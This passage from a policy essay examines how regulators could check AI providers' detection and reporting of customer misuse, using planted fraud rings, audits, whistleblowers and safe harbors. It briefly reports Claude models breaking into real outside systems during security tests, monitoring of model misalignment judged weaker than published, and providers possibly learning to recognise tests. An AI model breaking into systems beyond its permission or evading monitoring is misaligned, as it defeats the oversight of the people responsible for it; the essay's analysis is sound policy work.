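OpenAI published its more flexible criteria on April 28, the day before Edelson PC filed the seven suits, so the complaints can't have caused the post. But OpenAI's lawyers would have expected suits after a mass shooting by a user the company had banned, and publicity and political anger had already begun. The April change is therefore better evidence that OpenAI reacted to the scandal and to what it feared would follow than that any court forced it to act.

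By October, all three pressures had grown. OpenAI faced 37 claims and the province's suit, Mother Jones had published the first of its articles, and Parliament was considering Bill C-34. The new power to end chats resembles the bill's requirement to interrupt users who express violent intentions, and the limits on answers about weapons and past attacks fit the design claims. OpenAI could have been responding to the bill or the claims, or only to the advice of the violence prevention experts it says it consults.

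The lawsuits have also added to the publicity, through the allegations about OpenAI's executives and the order to release the logs. This makes the effects of liability and publicity hard to separate, even in principle. Other providers could offer a better test. If fear of liability drives referrals, companies that face similar legal risks but have had little bad publicity should also have lowered their thresholds for referral. Checking this would require referral counts from several companies, from before and after the shooting.

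Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that cases like this show the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A reporting requirement would have addressed OpenAI's decision in June 2025 not to report Van Rootselaar, provided the threshold for reporting covered what Van Rootselaar had written by then. It would not make other companies look for such users. OpenAI could hardly stop screening after apologizing for its failure to report, but a start-up that does not yet screen its users may read the complaints and decide that it is legally safer not to start.

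## Underreporting and how a regulator could check

A provider that fears the consequences of finding misuse may underreport it, telling the authorities or the public about less misuse than it found, or than it would have found had it looked. It can stop searching, search but record little, count only the worst cases, or send the authorities reports that arrive too late or contain too little to act on. A rule that discourages one of these practices can encourage another, so a regulator would need to check a provider's reports against evidence that the provider doesn't control.

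### Four ways to report less

The hypothetical provider with no investigators, which truthfully reports zero cases, underreports by not searching. Another provider might search but not record the fraud it finds. For example, its investigator might notice that four bank cards pay for thirty accounts, ban the accounts, and file the case as a breach of the terms of service without mentioning fraud. A provider can also set a high threshold for what counts, such as treating a scam as fraud only after a victim complains. OpenAI had a high threshold for calling the police when it decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Lastly, a provider can report the gold-trading ring three months after finding it, or report it immediately but only as "a cluster of accounts", without the card numbers a detective needs.

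| Form of underreporting | Rules that discourage it | Rules that encourage it |
|---|---|---|
| Not searching | A duty to run an adequate search | A penalty for each case found; a duty to report only known cases |
| Not recording | A duty to log every flag and the reason for dismissing it | Liability for what the firm knew; short limits on keeping data |
| High threshold | A definition of reportable misuse that the regulator writes | Criteria that each firm writes for itself; penalties for false alarms |
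| Late or vague reports | A deadline and a list of required details | A deadline that starts only when the firm confirms a case |

Some of the rules in the last column exist for good reasons. Limits on keeping data protect honest users, but they also give a provider a plausible excuse for having no records. Penalties for false alarms help keep innocent people from being investigated by the police, though they also make borderline cases risky to report.

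Several of the laws and bills of 2026 set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The effect of such a deadline depends on when it starts to run. If a similar rule gave a provider 15 days from the moment it confirmed a case of misuse, the provider could put off reporting by leaving the case unconfirmed. If the 15 days began with the classifier's first flag, the provider would send many vague reports before anyone had investigated properly.

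### When a rising count is good news

In one year, a provider finds and reports 200 frauds. The next year it reports 400. Any of these changes could explain the increase:

| | Frauds committed | Share the provider finds | Frauds reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Second year, if misuse doubled | 2,000 | 20% | 400 |
| Second year, if detection improved | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
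| Second year, if the provider began to count minor cases | 1,000 serious and 1,000 minor | 20% | 400 |
| Second year, if misuse fell and detection improved a lot | 500 | 80% | 400 |

In the last row, fraud fell by half during the year, but newspapers would report that it had doubled. A regulator that penalized the provider for this apparent increase would be punishing it for a successful year.

Anthropic also missed an incident at first when it searched for misconduct by its own models, which is a different problem from misuse by customers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noticed a set that the scan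 had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's published count rose from three to four because the company searched more files, not because a model had broken into anything new. It discovered the gap while preparing to show its files to an outsider, so a duty to share records can improve a company's search even before the outsider reads them.

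### A bank that chose not to look

American banks have had to monitor customers for decades, but in October 2024 TD Bank, the country's tenth-largest, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering program. According to IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024. Senior executives had imposed a "flat cost paradigm", under which the budget could not grow from year to year, although profits and risks did.

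TD Bank also failed to record and report much of what its staff noticed. It told branches to stop filing internal reports on unusual transactions by certain suspicious customers. A jewelry business moved nearly $120 million through shell accounts over two years before the bank reported it. In another scheme, criminals gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 and deposited large amounts of cash. The bank's required reports on these deposits did not identify who had made them.

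TD Bank's program looked adequate on paper, but federal regulators and the bank's own auditors repeatedly pointed out weaknesses in the monitoring, which stayed essentially the same from 2014 to 2022. So the regulators could tell working detection from paperwork, at least in part, as the fifth premise requires. The first premise failed, because for years nothing the regulators did or threatened outweighed the savings.

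The penalties eventually totaled $3.1 billion, including $1.89 billion to the Justice Department, according to Fortune (2024). That is a little more than $300 million a year over nearly ten years of violations. The bank also had to accept an outside monitor for three years. It kept its charter, the license under which a national bank operates, but the bank regulator capped its assets, a rare step according to VoterVoice's *NJ's TD Bank pleads guilty to US charges, will pay $3 billion*. The cap limits the bank's growth but lets existing customers keep their accounts, much as a ban on new customers would for an AI provider.

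TD Bank is an extreme case, so it is weak evidence of how well the average bank monitors its customers. But it shows that a licensed firm can neglect detection for most of a decade while its supervisors know about the problem. An AI regulator would therefore need evidence of poor detection strong enough to act on before the neglect caused a scandal.

### Planting a fraud ring

One way to get such evidence is for officials to open accounts, behave like a fraud ring, and see whether the provider notices. This measures the share of cases that the provider misses, which is hard to estimate from a random sample of real accounts when misuse is rare. Testers from the Department of Homeland Security did something similar at American airports in 2015 and got banned items past the screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate that routine figures on confiscated items could not have revealed.

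Planted cases would also make a provider's count easier to interpret. If the provider finds 20 of 100 planted rings in the first year and 40 of 100 in the second, its detection has probably doubled. If it then reports 400 real frauds, the true number is around 1,000. If it still finds only 20 planted rings in the second year but reports more fraud, either misuse has grown or the provider has started to count minor cases. Officials can check whether it is counting minor cases by planting some of those too.

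Planting 100 rings gives only a rough estimate of a provider's detection rate. A provider that finds 40 of them might catch 30% to 50% of such rings. If it finds eight of 20, the range is about 20% to 60%, which is too wide to justify suspending a license.

If each ring takes 40 hours to set up and run, 100 rings take 4,000 hours, or two people's work for a year. The officials also need phones, payment cards and internet connections that cannot be traced to the government. All of this costs much less than a $40 million detection program. Slow crimes take more work to imitate. The gold-trading ring writes to each victim for weeks, so somebody has to write the victims' replies, although a language model could write most of them.

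Making the tests realistic is the harder problem. Officials imitate crimes they already know about, so a good score is weak evidence that a provider would detect new ones. A provider could also learn to recognize the tests. In 2015 American regulators exposed Volkswagen for installing software that detected an emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. An AI provider could similarly look for new accounts that misbehave in textbook ways and neglect older accounts with a more ordinary mix of requests.

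Reporting is harder to test than flagging. A fake plan for a school shooting could send armed police to an empty house, so somebody has to intercept the report. If that person works for the provider, the test may not stay secret. Tests that involve weapons also need a tester whom the government trusts with sensitive information, because the model might reveal it.

### Auditors who can read the logs

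An auditor inside the company can see things that a planted case would not reveal, such as how many people review flags and how often they dismiss them. She can also check whether anyone raised the threshold shortly before a report was due, and read a sample of the accounts banned for breaching the provider's terms to see whether they were really used for fraud. But users lose some privacy because more strangers see their data, and the provider has to trust the auditor with details that would help criminals avoid detection.

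A review that METR published in October 2026 suggests that private evidence can change an outsider's opinion of a company's monitoring. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. This risk differs from crime by customers, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) mainly describes how the company monitors models that it uses internally, rather than how it detects misuse.

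The reviewers based their review only on the internal version of the August report, so they did not inspect logs. They called the review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of its safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

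A modest amount of unpublished material was enough to lower informed reviewers' opinion of a company's monitoring. This is one judgment about one company, not a measured rate of misses. But threat reports on misuse may well have the same weakness, because the provider chooses which cases to include.

Outside review can also improve what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, on the danger that models might automate AI research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

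Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review but did neither. In the next assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. A provider would have at least as good a reason to redact a description of its fraud detection, since criminals would read it, so a regulator would need its own right to see the full version.

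Another weakness of voluntary access is that the company can end it. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR employees nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The month before, when the plan was still a proposal, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. Gyges's most serious objection was that METR is not independent, because some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and it accepts free use of those companies' models, though no cash. Gyges also considered METR's staff of about 35 far too small for the job. The objection Gyges ranked least important was that Anthropic can end the arrangement, while a bank cannot opt out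 of government supervision.

The flat no goes too far, since METR did publish criticism of Anthropic's monitoring. But the last objection, that the provider can end the access, deserves more weight than Gyges gave it, because a provider with something to hide would have the most reason to do so. A license condition could prevent this by making access compulsory.

### Who pays the auditor

Requiring audits leaves open who chooses and pays the auditor. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier and give it unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. Because the developer would be the verifier's customer, a strict verifier could lose the contract to a lenient one. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, to report each year on how independent the verifiers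 were.

There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects how truthfully they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment reported in 2013, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it does not isolate the effect of payment. A regulator could copy all of them by charging AI providers a fee to fund audits, assigning the auditors itself and having some of their work rechecked.

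An earlier federal draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, relied more on the auditor's license. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office, officials could revoke the license for serious failures of independence or for obsolete methods. The draft would also make auditors immune from claims for losses that an audited model caused. That would make it easier to find willing auditors but remove one of their reasons to be careful.

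Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a more basic objection. She worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that others could verify or refute. She is writing about the danger that people lose control of AI, which has no settled measurements, but misuse detection is easier to measure. A provider could claim, for example, that it finds 40% of romance scams within two weeks of the first message, and officials could test that with planted scam rings. Today's threat reports contain few claims of this kind, so a regulator would first have to require providers to make them.

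### What the police and the employees know

When the police arrest a fraud ring, its phones and laptops may show which chatbot it used. A regulator can then ask whether the provider had flagged those accounts before the police contacted it. If 30 arrested fraudsters used one provider and the provider had already flagged 12, it detected 40% of them. The regulator can also compare the date of each flag with the date of the provider's report to find late reports.

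Unlike planted cases, these involve real criminals, but probably the careless ones. Someone who leaves traces for the police is also likely to leave them for the provider, so 40% would overstate the share of all fraudsters the provider catches. Arrests can come years after the crime, by which time the provider may have deleted the conversations. Victims complain sooner but can rarely name the model. The police would have to start recording which AI services appear on seized devices, which would add little work to each case but take a long time to produce useful numbers.

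Employees often know about poor detection much earlier. Fortune reports that one TD Bank manager emailed another about a laundering scheme, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL". Other employees called the bank an "easy target" in internal messages. If any of them had reported this to the government in 2016, and the government had listened, the neglect might have ended years sooner.

The Great American draft would protect employees of AI companies who report violations of federal AI law. An employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back, along with twice the lost pay plus interest and compensation for other losses. This costs the government little, but double back pay may not do much to reassure an employee whose shares are worth millions. Some reports will come from people with a grudge, and an employee who copies conversations as proof exposes the users who wrote them.

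The protection also depends on what the law requires. If no federal AI law requires a provider to look for misuse, an employee who reveals that managers have disbanded the investigations team may not be reporting a violation. A license condition requiring detection would therefore help whistleblowers too, as long as the protection covered breaches of the license. Even then, an employee who reports that nobody is searching for fraud cannot report the frauds that a search would have found.

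### Leniency for prompt reports

A safe harbor protects a firm from penalties if the firm meets certain conditions, such as reporting promptly. In theory, a large enough reduction in penalties makes it worthwhile for a firm to look for violations and report them. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy reduces penalties for companies that systematically monitor their own compliance and disclose the violations they find.

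Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied whether firms that report themselves improve. They looked at facilities covered by the Clean Air Act that had disclosed a violation and committed to policing themselves. They counted the abnormal events, such as accidents, that released toxic pollution, and measured how closely regulators examined the facilities afterward.

On average, participating facilities had fewer such events, and regulators inspected them less often. But Toffel and Short found that both effects were significant only at facilities that already had clean records, so regulators seem to have distinguished these facilities from those with a history of violations.

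The published version of the study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), was more favorable to self-reporting. It again found that regulators moved enforcement away from firms that reported themselves. Those firms improved their compliance and environmental performance, which Toffel and Short take as a sign that the firms deserved the lighter enforcement.

However, companies chose whether to take part, and those that already planned to clean up had more reason to join. They also used the policy more for paperwork violations than for serious emissions. A regulator can therefore receive many honest reports under such a policy and still learn little about the worst violations.

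Toffel and Short explain that a company's promise to police itself identifies it as a good firm only if a bad firm would lose too much by making the same promise. Any firm can publish a code of conduct for almost nothing, but admitting a violation costs more. An AI provider that reports the gold-trading ring admits nothing about its own conduct, so its report is a weaker sign of good detection than a factory's report of its own violation. The provider could report the ten most obvious rings each month, gain a reputation for openness, and neglect the rest.

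A safe harbor for AI providers should therefore cover only the reported case. A provider that reported the ring promptly would not be penalized for it, but would face the same planted tests and audits as before. Providers that had done well on the tests for some years could later get lighter inspection, since the environmental policy worked where records were clean.

The rule also has to distinguish an early report from late cooperation. TD Bank did not disclose its crimes voluntarily, but it still got 20% off its criminal penalty for cooperating after the investigation began. If an AI provider could get most of the benefit that way, it would have little reason to report the thirty accounts before a detective asked about them.
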